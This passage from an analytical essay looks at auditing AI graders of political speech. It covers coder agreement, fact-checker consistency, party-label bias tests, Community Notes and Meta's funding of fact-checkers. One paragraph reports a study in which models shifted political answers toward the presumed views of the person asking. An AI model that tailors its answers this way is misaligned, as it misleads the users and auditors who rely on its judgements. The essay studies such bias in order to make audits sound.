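The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better on incivility. But a stronger model can't solve the problem with rationality, because the coders whose labels count as correct hardly agree with each other. If a model and a coder differ, an auditor can't tell which is wrong. Liu found much the same with counterarguments. Agreement was only 0.48 between the two trained coders and 0.48 between the models and the lead coder, and Liu thought the codebook's wording had lowered both figures.

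Weak standards leave operators a lot of discretion. In one comparison, researchers gave the same Llama model two prompts for finding rational comments, one short and one close to the full codebook. The F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.46 and 0.47. But the figures in the supplement imply that the model called about 10% of the comments rational under the short prompt and about 52% under the long one. Human coders had called about 18% rational. An auditor who saw only the F1 scores would think the choice of prompt made no difference.

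Models can also rank speeches correctly while giving them the wrong scores. In *Populism Meets AI*, Tamaki, Chatterley and colleagues (2025) had models grade 12 political speeches for populism on a scale from 0 to 2. The strongest models came close to expert coders. Most of the others scored speeches with almost no populism too high and the most populist ones too low, but kept the types of speech in the right order. Twelve speeches is a very small sample, but the pattern is worth testing for. A politician who never insults anyone has a fair complaint if the system gives her a middling score, even if she still ranks first.

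### Whether fact-checkers agree with one another

Professional fact-checkers don't always reach the same verdict on a factual claim, even though such a verdict looks easier to audit than a mark for reasoning, since the evidence may settle the matter.

In 2018 the political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten received a verdict from both. Their agreement on those statements, measured by kappa, was about 0.5, lower than social scientists usually accept. They mostly agreed on statements that were clearly true or clearly false, but agreed much less in the middle of the scale, where PolitiFact uses labels such as "half true" and "mostly false".

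Sian Lee and colleagues found far more agreement in 2023. Of 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, only one had truly conflicting verdicts after the researchers set aside small differences in rating, which affected about three pairs in ten. Snopes also checks many viral rumours, which tend to be more clearly false than a politician's choice of statistic.

Another 2023 study, by David Markowitz and colleagues, suggests how both results can be right. It compared the Post's and PolitiFact's ratings of statements by Donald Trump. The two agreed only moderately about how deceptive a statement was, but almost completely about whether it was false. The Post's database listed only claims the newspaper considered false or misleading, so the study could not measure how often the two would agree that a statement was true.

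Fact-checkers therefore seem to agree on whether a claim is basically true or false but disagree on the degree. That is reassuring for a reader who wants to know whether a rumour is false, but less so for a politician with a track-record rating, which converts those degrees into numbers. Suppose a rating scores 20 of a senator's claims on a six-step scale. If one fact-checker is a step harsher than another on ten of them, her average falls by half a step. If her rival is less than half a step behind, the ranking depends on which fact-checker the operator relied on.

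The same caution applies to the finding that Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agree with one another. Fact-checkers usually agree about plainly false claims but often disagree about half-truths, so matching their rate of agreement is a low standard for half-truths.

### The objection to rewarding calm argument

Some political theorists think graders could agree perfectly and still apply a standard that favours people who already have power.

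In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders argued that listeners do not give everyone's reasons the same hearing. She cited research on American juries, in which men and people of higher status tended to talk more and to lead the discussion. She thought that asking everyone to be calm and reasonable does not correct this, because some people have more practice at sounding reasonable and listeners are more willing to believe them. She wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without first having to present it as a common concern.

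Iris Marion Young made a related argument in 1996, that the norms of deliberation come from parliaments, courts and universities and favour speech that is formal, general and free of emotion. People from other backgrounds may speak with more feeling, or argue from particular cases, and listeners then discount what they say. Young wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count alongside argument.

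The DQI is open to this objection. Its coders give only 1 out of 3 for justification to a speaker who supports a demand with illustrations alone. A member of parliament who describes what a police raid did to one family in her constituency and asks for a change in the law could get a 1 for justification. She could also get a 0 for content because she spoke for her constituents. A colleague who offers two abstract arguments about public order would get a 3 for justification. Steenbergen and colleagues concede some of this. They note that critics of Habermas value humour, which the index has no category for, and they advise coders to keep notes on whatever the codes miss.

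One reply to this objection is to widen the codebook, as the Knesset codebook based on academic literature does. It includes a criterion, credited to Young, that covers personal stories, emotional language and courtesies toward opponents. The objection therefore applies to particular criteria, which an operator can change.

But a wider codebook still contains a view about how people should speak. The two original transcript-based codebooks show how easily that view can shift. The same model wrote both from the same ten meetings, and bereaved families attended some of them. The version from the English prompt has a criterion called emotional regulation, which treats bereaved parents confronting lawmakers as a sign of high emotional tension. The version from the Hebrew prompt credits a committee for stopping its work to let such families speak. The models agreed much more about the Hebrew criterion,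 with an alpha of at least 0.36 compared with 0.15 for the English one. The higher agreement makes the Hebrew criterion easier to audit, but it can't establish which committee behaved better.

Defenders of reasoned argument can also point out that it protects weaker speakers. A minister who has to give reasons can't rely on rank alone, and a backbencher with a good argument can embarrass him. Sanders's evidence also concerned ordinary citizens on juries. Members of parliament have staff and practice in public speaking, so the objection is much weaker against a system that grades only them than against one that grades citizens at a public meeting.

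### The objection that many claims can't be checked

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers treat political facts as clearer than they are. For example, fact-checkers give one verdict to a statement that contains several claims, or rate a prediction before anyone can know whether it will come true. A politician who reads ambiguous evidence differently from the fact-checker then looks like a liar.

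The sentence "our tax cut created two million jobs" combines two claims, and a single label for it hides the difference between them. Official statistics can show whether employment rose by two million. Whether the tax cut caused the rise depends on what would have happened without it, and economists may reasonably disagree about that.

Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that Uscinski and Butler had condemned all fact-checking because some of it was flawed. She pointed out that separate fact-checking organisations gave consistent verdicts on the same political advertisements. If the facts were as ambiguous as the critics believed, the organisations should have disagreed far more often. Uscinski rejected her argument in a rejoinder whose title called the epistemology of fact-checking "still naïve".

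Amazeen provides good evidence that fact-checking isn't arbitrary, but this evidence doesn't show that the verdicts are right, and it covers only the claims that fact-checkers chose to examine. Sensible fact-checkers avoid claims that no evidence could settle. Software that labels every sentence in a speech will grade those claims too, unless its operator designs it not to. An auditor could test whether it does by entering predictions, value judgements and disputed claims about causes, and counting how often the system gives no verdict.

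### What an auditor could settle

An audit requires good agreement between graders, but agreement doesn't settle the political choice of what counts as good speech. In the DQI's own test, two coders agreed better on whether a speaker had appealed to the common good, with a kappa of 0.78, than on how complete the justification was, so an auditor could check the common-good labels quite easily. But Liu left that criterion out because political theorists dispute whether an appeal to the common good is better than an appeal to a group's interests.

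| What the system grades | What an auditor could check | What remains a political choice |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking time and interruptions | Whether the counts are correct | How orderly a debate ought to be |
| Insults and decorum | Whether the labels match those of trained people | What counts as an insult, and how much manners should matter |
| Plain factual claims | Whether the verdict fits the evidence | Which claims deserve checking |
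| Degrees of truth | Whether the operator applies its own scale consistently | Where "half true" ends |
| Completeness of an argument | Whether the labels match, on single speeches where people agree | Whether a personal story counts as a reason |
| Response to counterarguments | Little, until coders agree better | Which opponents deserve an answer |
| Appeals to the common good | Whether the speaker made one | Whether that is better than speaking for a group |
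| Overall quality | Whether the arithmetic is right | The criteria and their weights |

Before testing the software, an auditor should have people score a sample of speeches independently and publish how well they agreed on each criterion. These raters should come from opposing parties, because two political scientists trained in the same method may agree on how respectful a speech is when voters would not. If the raters' agreement on a criterion is low, such as an alpha of 0.23, the auditor should decline to certify any scores on that criterion, even if the software closely matches one of the raters.

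On present evidence, a system that labels insults or one that checks simple factual claims could pass such a test, but a system that ranks politicians by how well they reason probably could not. Its operator could still publish the ranking as an opinion, along with how closely the human coders agreed.

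## Whether unequal scores between parties show bias

A system could label insults as reliably as trained people do and still find far more of them in one party's speeches. That party will usually call the system biased. It may be right, or its politicians may insult people more. The scores alone don't show which explanation is correct, so an operator can't tell from them whether the grader needs fixing.

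### Who gets flagged on Community Notes

Republicans tend to do badly in misinformation studies that rely on fact-checkers' verdicts, and many of them reply that fact-checkers lean left. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used Community Notes instead, where a note appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. They collected 218,382 proposed notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. They inferred each poster's party from social connections and, where needed, by using a language model to analyze the person's posts.

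| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Number of helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Republicans' posts drew 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts did. Renault and colleagues tested whether Republicans simply post more, but in a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats had written more. After they accounted for the post's topic and the poster's followers, verified status and volume of posts, the odds that raters would find a note helpful were still about 63% higher if the post came from a Republican. When they used only one of their two methods of inferring party from social connections, the ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method.

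The researchers also considered whether Democrats might be overrepresented among the contributors. Such a group would propose more notes on Republicans' posts, but the rule requiring agreement across viewpoints should then reject the unfair ones and narrow the gap. Instead, the gap widened, with Republicans' posts receiving 60% of proposed notes and 70% of those rated helpful. The rule did filter out most notes on Joe Biden's posts, where contributors proposed 1,011 and raters found 13 helpful.

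This is good evidence against the simplest charge of bias, that hostile raters pushed unfair notes through. It is weaker evidence that Republicans mislead people more often, because the rule filters out bad notes but doesn't make up for good ones that nobody wrote. Suppose each party makes 100 misleading posts, and contributors write successful notes on 70 of the Republicans' posts and 30 of the Democrats'. Republicans would get 2.3 times as many notes even though both parties made the same number of misleading posts.

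Science 2.0, a science blog, made this objection in a hostile post about the study, arguing that Republicans might only be "caught twice as often". It wrongly assumed the researchers couldn't have seen the scoring algorithm, which X publishes, but its point about who gets caught is fair. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 98,685 posts on which at least five users had asked for a note. Contributors were more likely to write one if the poster was a Republican, but also if a language model judged the post misleading, so they don't choose targets by party alone.

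The higher success rate of notes on Republicans' posts is some evidence against the objection. If contributors were searching those posts for any excuse to write a note, more of the notes should have failed. But contributors would also have a high success rate if they chose their Republican targets carefully or wrote better notes about them.

Renault and colleagues go a little too far when they write that the asymmetry "cannot be attributed to political bias on the part of raters". Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters give about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more polarised than the rest. When they reran X's code without a small fraction of the most active raters, it selected a substantially different set of notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*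 (2025) tested the same code on simulated ratings and found it highly sensitive to raters who mark down notes that don't suit their politics. Both results show that the rule doesn't remove every effect of partisanship, though neither shows that the errors hurt Republicans more than Democrats.

Differences in chatbots' verdicts on the two parties may also reflect which posts users ask them to check. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that both Grok and Perplexity rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. But users from both parties were more likely to ask about Republicans' posts, perhaps because those posts looked more doubtful or because the most provocative ones spread further. A fair comparison requires checking a random sample of posts from each party.

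### Equal totals or equal errors

Suppose an auditor does this with 1,000 posts from each of two parties, and finds that 40 of Party A's posts and 80 of Party B's are misleading. The grader under audit catches 80% of misleading posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, whichever party they come from. The number it flags from each party is:

$$A: \; 0.80 \times 40 + 0.01 \times 960 = 41.6$$

$$B: \; 0.80 \times 80 + 0.01 \times 920 = 73.2$$

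Party B gets about 73 flags and Party A about 42, although the grader treats their posts the same way. Party B might demand that the operator adjust the system until the totals match. If the operator lowered B's total by missing more of its misleading posts, the grader could catch only about 32 of B's 80 misleading posts, or 40%. If the operator raised A's total by flagging more of its honest posts, the grader would have to flag about 41 of them instead of 10.

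| | Party A | Party B | Party B after equalising the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Misleading posts caught | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Total flagged | 42 | 73 | 42 |
| Share of misleading posts caught | 80% | 80% | 40% |

If each party received the same number of flags, Party B's politicians would thus escape a flag 60% of the time when they mislead people, compared with 20% for Party A's. An operator that wants to be even-handed can check the same number of posts from each party, but it shouldn't promise to find the same number of faults.

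Party A could also complain, because about 23% of the flags on its posts are mistakes, compared with 13% of the flags on B's. A has fewer misleading posts for the grader to find, so wrong flags make up a larger share of its total. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who studied software that predicts which offenders will reoffend, proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when two groups differ in how often they do what the grader is looking for. An imperfect grader can't miss the same share of cases in each group, wrongly flag the same share of the innocent in each, and also be right equally often when it flags someone from either group.

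An auditor has to say in advance which of these kinds of equality matters most. The first two are better tests of bias, because they measure how the system treats politicians who misled people and those who didn't. The third matters more to a voter who sees a flag and wants to know whether to believe it, so the auditor should report it too.

Real graders can make many more mistakes than the one in the example. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), the model GPT-5.4 mini, at one setting, flagged 92.3% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, but also wrongly flagged 47.8% of those it had rated true or mostly true. With those error rates, the grader would flag about 496 of Party A's posts and 514 of Party B's. The totals would be nearly equal because the many wrong flags would hide the real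 difference between the parties. The model would probably do better on ordinary posts, since PolitiFact picks claims that people might doubt, but near-equal totals still don't prove that a grader is good.

Measuring error rates takes more work than counting flags. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a grader catches 80% of one party's misleading posts but only 70% of the other's, an auditor needs about 290 misleading posts from each. If 4% of Party A's posts are misleading, people would have to read more than 7,000 to find that many. An auditor can reduce the reading by sampling more heavily from posts the grader rated suspicious and then adjusting the results for the oversampling, as pollsters do when they interview extra people from a small group.

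### The same words under different labels

An auditor can test for one kind of bias without deciding which posts are misleading. The auditor runs the same text through the grader several times, changing only the party label. If the scores vary more than they do when the label also stays the same, the label is affecting the score.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, ran an early version of this test on four models from OpenAI and Meta. They used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, which earlier researchers had used to test human coders. Each model classified the statements as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Every statement was presented once without a party and once with each of four party labels, so "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might begin "We Greens stand for".

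The Green label made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to code a statement as positive than with no label. The centre-left Social Democrats' label made them 6.7 points more likely to do so. The far-right Freedom Party's label made them 17.2 points more likely to code a statement as negative. Only the Green and Freedom Party labels had affected the human coders, and the effects were smaller than in the models.

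However, "negative" here means opposed to immigration, which is a stance and not a grade of quality. A party label is also reasonable evidence of what a vague sentence means, since a "modern and objective" policy from the Freedom Party probably involves fewer immigrants than one from the Greens. That reasoning would not justify a 17-point shift in a civility score, because "my opponent is a crook" is a personal attack whichever party the speaker belongs to.

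### What newer tests found

Those four models are now well out of date. A test from November 2026 comes closer to grading, although it used a fairly small model. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) took 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and removed the leaders' and parties' names. They then told OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to play 791 invented people with different values and react to the posts. They presented each post without an author and also under each leader's name, regardless of who had written it.

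Adding the name of either the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo to posts lowered their average rating by 0.10 on a scale from −1 (rejecting the post) to +1 (supporting it). Adding the name of Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party Vox, lowered it by 0.19. Each of the three names also made posts seem less legitimate and more offensive, and those judgements are closer than support or rejection to the ones a civility grader makes.

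Both the content of a post and the name on it affected its score, but content had a far larger effect. Without a name, Sánchez's posts averaged 0.47 and Abascal's averaged −0.35, a gap of 0.82. Changing the name on the same post from Sánchez to Abascal lowered the average by only 0.09. Yeste and colleagues caution that the model may have recognised Abascal's style or positions without his name, in which case some of the 0.82 gap could be bias too. The scores also reflect whether the invented people agreed with a post, which is a poor guide to its quality.

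In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) put the names of 984 politicians into sentences whose wording alone should determine the mark. For example, a sentence reporting that someone "maintained undisclosed business ties" describes a conflict of interest whoever the person is. They tested 16 models that anyone can download, which gave somewhat better marks to politicians of the left and centre than to those of the right and far right. Larger models were more biased, but models trained to follow instructions were less biased than those that weren't.

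The average difference between the two political groups was small, at about 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a typical difference between names in the same sentence. It also varied by task, with far-right politicians doing slightly better than others on leadership. The scale doesn't measure how many published labels such a difference would change, which an operator would want to know.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) also found a bias against right-wing conservative parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. But the study asked small or older models whether to vote for motions, so a model could have been reacting to the policies it associated with a party.

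The smallest effects come from a test about countries. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 to judge answers about international conflicts. Replacing the countries' names with placeholders changed the average score by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.13 for GLM-4.7, on a scale from 0 to 15. This suggests that a careful judge can largely ignore names, but models may treat parties differently from countries. No published test appears to have swapped party labels to see whether a leading current model's civility or reasoning scores change. Any operator could run such a test in an afternoon, and should do so before publishing a ranking.

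### How to run a fair swap

Some posts make no sense under another party's name. A post that defends the government's record fits Sánchez but not his rivals. Yeste and colleagues estimate that at least 46% of the posts in their study were implausible under at least one of the names, and the score penalties were largest in those cases. The model may therefore have been reacting to the mismatch between post and name as much as to the politician.

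*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an extreme case from an earlier experiment. A model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when no author was named and 0% when the statement was attributed to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. The drop could reflect prejudice or a clumsy response to a speaker who seemed out of character, and the scores don't show which. An auditor should therefore use texts that either party could plausibly have produced, and report results for implausible texts separately.

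An invented party is a useful control. *Poli-Bias* included fictional countries, whose names carry no reputation, to measure how much the placeholder wording alone changed scores. If a civility score falls by the same amount under "Labour", "Conservative" and an invented party, the grader lowers scores for party labels in general. If it falls only under "Conservative", the Conservatives have good grounds to complain of bias.

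The auditor should also keep its own politics out of the prompt. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that when models were told the person asking political questions was, for example, a researcher at a progressive or a conservative think tank, their answers moved toward that person's presumed views. Two auditors from opposing parties could each find the bias they expected because they had told the model who they were.

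### Hiding the party from the grader

The obvious remedy for a label effect is to remove the label before scoring. Törnberg and Chueri (2025) did this in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, which used GPT-4.1 to grade about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. The model received the text of each tweet but no separate information about its author or their party. By 2021–22, it rated 12.7% of tweets from nationalist and radical-right parties as severely uncivil, compared with 8.8% for the radical left, 5.6% for social democrats and 4.4% for conservatives.

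The model didn't see party labels, so they can't explain that gap, though hashtags and familiar slogans may still have revealed some parties. Törnberg and Chueri therefore also compared the model's marks with those of four trained coders on 1,195 tweets. The model found only 65% of the severely uncivil tweets, but 84% of those it flagged were flagged correctly. Where its marks differed from the coders' on radical-right tweets, they were mostly too lenient, so the real gap is probably larger than the reported one. If a radical-right party complained and its scores were corrected, they could get worse.

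Their results also show why a gap between parties may partly reflect whether they are in government and which topics they tweet about. The odds of severe incivility were 38% lower for parties in government than for parties in opposition, after accounting for other differences. Tweets about migration or law and order were also much less civil than tweets about education. A dashboard that ranks parties could therefore rank them differently after an election, even if their politicians' character had not changed. It would be fairer to compare parties in similar roles and on the same topics, or at least to show readers that comparison alongside the overall ranking.

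Hiding the party makes a fact-checking system somewhat less accurate. "I voted against the bill" may be true for one politician and false for another, so the system has to know who is speaking. The operator could still give it the politician's voting record without naming the party.

### What a swap would miss

A grader can pass every label-swap test and still treat a party unfairly, because parties use different words and take different positions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) gave three small open models a set of tweets about abortion, without party labels. According to the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, but the models classified only 27.9% to 43.9% that way. They tended to label strong opposition as neutral. A label-swap test might miss this error, since a model could make it whether a tweet was labeled Republican or Democratic, but the error would mainly affect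 people who oppose abortion.

The choice of texts can also affect which side looks worse. Radical-right politicians had the worst record in the tweets Törnberg and Chueri studied. But *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) found that people who commented only on conservative channels had an average toxicity score of 0.215, compared with 0.252 for those who commented only on liberal ones. The results don't conflict, because the YouTube study covered ordinary commenters rather than politicians, but they show that an operator can't assume a pattern from one platform applies to a party everywhere.

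An auditor who wants to know why one party scores worse therefore needs three separate comparisons.

| Comparison | How to make it | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Have people mark random samples from each party, then count the grader's misses and wrong flags | The grader understands or treats one party's speech differently |
| Label-swap results | Score the same texts with no party, each real party and an invented one | The grader reacts to the party's name |
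| Choice of texts | Score both parties on the same platforms, topics and dates, then compare this with the operator's usual selection | The selection causes some of the gap |

If all three comparisons show equal results and one party still scores worse, its speech probably differs by the codebook's standard. The party can still argue that the standard is bad.

### Whose labels count as correct

Error rates are only as reliable as the reference labels, the human verdicts that the auditor treats as correct. Suppose that the people who labelled 80 of Party B's posts misleading were prejudiced against the party, and that 20 of those posts were actually fair. A grader without that prejudice would catch 80% of the 60 posts that really were misleading, or 48, and would flag almost none of the other 20. Measured against the prejudiced labels, it would seem to catch only about 60% of B's misleading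 posts, compared with 80% of A's. The auditor would conclude that an accurate grader was too lenient toward Party B. A grader that had learned the labellers' prejudice could pass with equal error rates.

Professional verdicts don't remove this difficulty. In *@Grok Is This True?*, human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's replies on X agreed with them significantly less often, 54.5% of the time, although the versions of Grok available to outside developers came close to the human rate. Because the fact-checkers disagreed so often, a grader's error rates could depend a good deal on whose verdicts the auditor chose.

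Recruiting markers from both parties helps but may not be enough to prevent bias. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared crowd workers' judgements of Australian political statements with those of experts. The workers overrated the truthfulness of Labor Party statements much more than Liberal Party ones, and their own politics made no clear difference. A balanced panel could therefore share an error that favours one side. The experts could also be wrong, and comparing the two groups can't show which one is.

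A better precaution is to repeat the calculation with labels from an independent source. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* did this for American politicians' links to untrustworthy websites. The study first used NewsGuard's ratings, which many Republicans reject, and then a second list compiled independently of NewsGuard. By the second list's labels, untrustworthy sites still accounted for 11.3% of Republicans' links and 0.3% of Democrats' in 2020–22. The compilers of both lists might have had similar politics, but NewsGuard's ratings alone can't explain the gap.

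An auditor of a speech-grading system could also invite each party to nominate some of the markers. It would calculate the grader's error rates separately with each side's labels and publish both results. If the grader treats the parties about equally with both sets of labels, a party would have little basis for still calling it biased. If each side's labels show bias against that side, the auditor should report that it couldn't determine whether the grader is biased and publish the posts on which the markers disagreed.

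## Whether money and political pressure bend the judges

An auditor who collects labels from both parties still needs someone to pay for the work, and a politician who dislikes the result may try to stop it. Fact-checkers have faced both problems for a decade. Many came to depend on money from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which hired them to check its users' posts and later accused them of bias.

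### What Meta paid for

Facebook started its fact-checking programme in December 2016, after critics accused it of letting false stories spread during Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. It paid outside organisations to rate posts for accuracy. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the fact-checkers judge the information and the company decides what to do about the post. It usually labelled a false post and showed it to fewer people, and its software then labelled copies of the same claim. The company said it had spent more than $100 million on fact-checking by 2022.

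Facebook's fact-checking programme largely exempted politicians. Fact-checkers could not rate posts or advertisements by candidates, officeholders or parties, although Facebook might label a link or video a politician shared if fact-checkers had already found it false. A fact-checker could therefore get a voter's false claim about postal ballots labelled, but not the same claim made by a senator in her own words on her own page. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, argued in 2019 that a private company should not referee political debates.

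There is a good argument for the exemption, since voters need to know what politicians say, even when it is false. But it also helped Facebook avoid many disputes with people who could regulate it. Community Notes, which replaced the programme in the United States, has no such exemption, so American politicians' Facebook posts are now more open to correction, in principle, than when Meta paid professional fact-checkers.

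### The charge of bias

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in January 2025, days before Trump returned to office, that the American programme would end, and the programme stopped that April. He said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Indicator, whose co-founder Alexios Mantzarlis ran the International Fact-Checking Network when the programme began, points out that he gave no evidence. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, argued more fully that experts have biases like everyone else, and that these showed in which claims they chose to check and how.

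Fact-checkers replied that Meta, not they, decided what happened to posts (Michigan Public, 2025). This is a good answer to people who call fact-checking censorship, but it doesn't answer Kaplan's objection, because even accurate verdicts can be unfair if they mostly cover one party.

The argument continued in June 2026, when fact-checkers met in Vilnius for GlobalFact, their annual conference. Holan, the network's director, said that politicians avoiding accountability had attacked fact-checkers, and that critics had accused them of bias "even when we made every effort to be fair and nonpartisan". Jacobson also quotes the keynote speaker, Nina Jankowicz, who had briefly led a US government board on disinformation, as saying that fact-checkers had done nothing wrong and that liars attacked them because their work was effective.

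Graham, a conservative editor, answered the same day in *LOL! PolitiFact Checkers Look Ridiculous Claiming We're So Fair and Nonpartisan!* (2026). He rated Holan's statement false and said that his site, NewsBusters, had documented the opposite. He also called Jacobson's report self-interested, because Jacobson works for PolitiFact, and Poynter owns both PolitiFact and the network that organised the conference.

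Graham is right about the shared ownership, which readers should know about. NewsBusters often supports its charge of bias by counting verdicts. PolitiFact does rate Republicans' claims false more often than Democrats', but unequal totals alone don't prove bias. Jankowicz's argument is no stronger, since politicians would also attack a fact-checker who really was biased.

### What losing the money did

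Nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of those active worldwide, were in Meta's programme in early 2025, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) describes what happened to the network's members that year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from Meta | 45.5% | 34.3% |
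| Average share of revenue from TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Organisations that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Organisations that added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| Organisations with budgets of $1 million or more | 11.3% | 17.0% |

The average shares for all sources of revenue add up to well over 100%, so each average probably leaves out organisations that got nothing from that source. Among 85 organisations that answered a separate question about Meta's programme, 37.7% got more than half their revenue from it. Only 22.6% of the wider group called their finances sustainable.

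Outsiders had trouble learning how much any one fact-checker depended on Meta. The Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact* reports that some outlets said Meta provided 20% to 30% of their budgets, while several gave no figure because they had signed non-disclosure agreements with the company. The network's code requires members to name their large funders, but the name is less useful if a contract hides the amount. Meta also gave money to the network itself, which certified the fact-checkers. Fox News' *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg’s pivot* describes one grant of $1 million for work on climate misinformation.

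The number of fact-checking outlets has fallen slightly since 2024. Jacobson reports that 30 closed and 10 opened in 2025, and that 437 were still active in mid-2026, 27 fewer than the 2024 record.

Outside the United States, Meta renewed many of its fact-checking contracts to the end of 2026, often for much less money, according to Indicator. In September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reported that Meta hopes notes will end the need for fact-checkers there. It also reported that fact-checking will continue unchanged during the test, when the public can't see any notes. Meta gave no date for switching from fact-checkers to notes.

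Meta also gave no measure of success, as Mündges (2026) objects in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. Mündges coordinates the European fact-checkers' network, whose members' income depends on the decision. He compares the roughly 50,000 notes that Americans produced in a year and a half with the 49.34 million pieces of content that got a fact-checking label in the EU in 2025.

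Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day with notes as it did with fact-checks, which is hard to reconcile with Mündges's figures unless Meta leaves out the copies that its software previously labeled. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that 3.0% of the Instagram posts fact-checked since April 2025 by the American bureau of AFP, the French news agency, carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Notes may cover more subjects, but on Instagram they rarely cover the claims that professional fact-checkers thought most worth correcting.

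### Whether the payments changed any verdicts

These figures are about whether fact-checkers survive and how much they cover. They don't show that anyone rated a claim differently because of who was paying.

Meta's money probably did affect which claims fact-checkers examined. A funder that exempts politicians can reduce the number of verdicts about them without influencing any individual verdict. Lucas Graves and colleagues described in 2023 how the field had turned from politicians' statements to viral rumours, partly because platforms paid for work on rumours. In the network's survey, the share of organisations that focused mostly on politics rose from 11% to 19% as Meta's share of revenue fell in 2025. This is consistent with Meta's money having had an effect, but many other things changed that year, so the survey can't show that it was the reason.

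Political pressure has affected what Facebook's users saw. In 2019 one of Facebook's fact-checking partners rated as false a claim by Live Action, an anti-abortion group, that abortion is never medically necessary. Four Republican senators wrote to Facebook, the fact-checker's customer, to complain that doctors who helped with the check had ties to abortion-rights groups. In response, Facebook removed the labels while the International Fact-Checking Network investigated. The network found that the fact-checker should have disclosed those ties.

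Other kinds of rating offer better evidence that payment can change a verdict. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged the companies. Once Standard & Poor's did the same, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

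Who appoints the judges matters too. Cass Sunstein and colleagues found that on contested subjects, American appeals judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted for the liberal side about 12 percentage points more often than those appointed by Republicans. They differed even though they have life tenure and apply the same law. An auditor with a vaguer standard, such as civility, would have even more room for political views.

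Meta's withdrawal makes a similar test of fact-checkers possible. A researcher could take claims that two organisations both checked, one that lost Meta's money and one that never had it. If $P$ is the share of claims that the paid organisation rated false, and $N$ is the share for the other, the effect of losing the money is roughly

$$(P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})$$

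If the first organisation's figure fell from 62% to 55% and the second's from 58% to 56%, the result would be −5 percentage points. Subtracting the second organisation's change removes the effect of any general shift in how false the claims were. The researcher would still have to show that nothing else had changed at the first organisation, which is difficult when it has just lost a third of its income and some of its staff.

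### When a government pays

Governments also fund people who judge speech. The end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, hurt fact-checkers in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to the International Fact-Checking Network. None of the 141 organisations in its survey described itself as government-affiliated, but government money can cause problems even without a formal link.

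The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British organisation, estimates the risk that a news site will spread disinformation and gives advertising companies a list of sites to avoid. The British Foreign Office gave it more than £2 million. It also won $100,000 in 2021 from the State Department's Global Engagement Center and got larger sums from the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds. In December 2022 it published a list of the ten American news sites it rated riskiest, including the New York Post, Reason and Newsmax. Critics counted all ten as conservative or libertarian.

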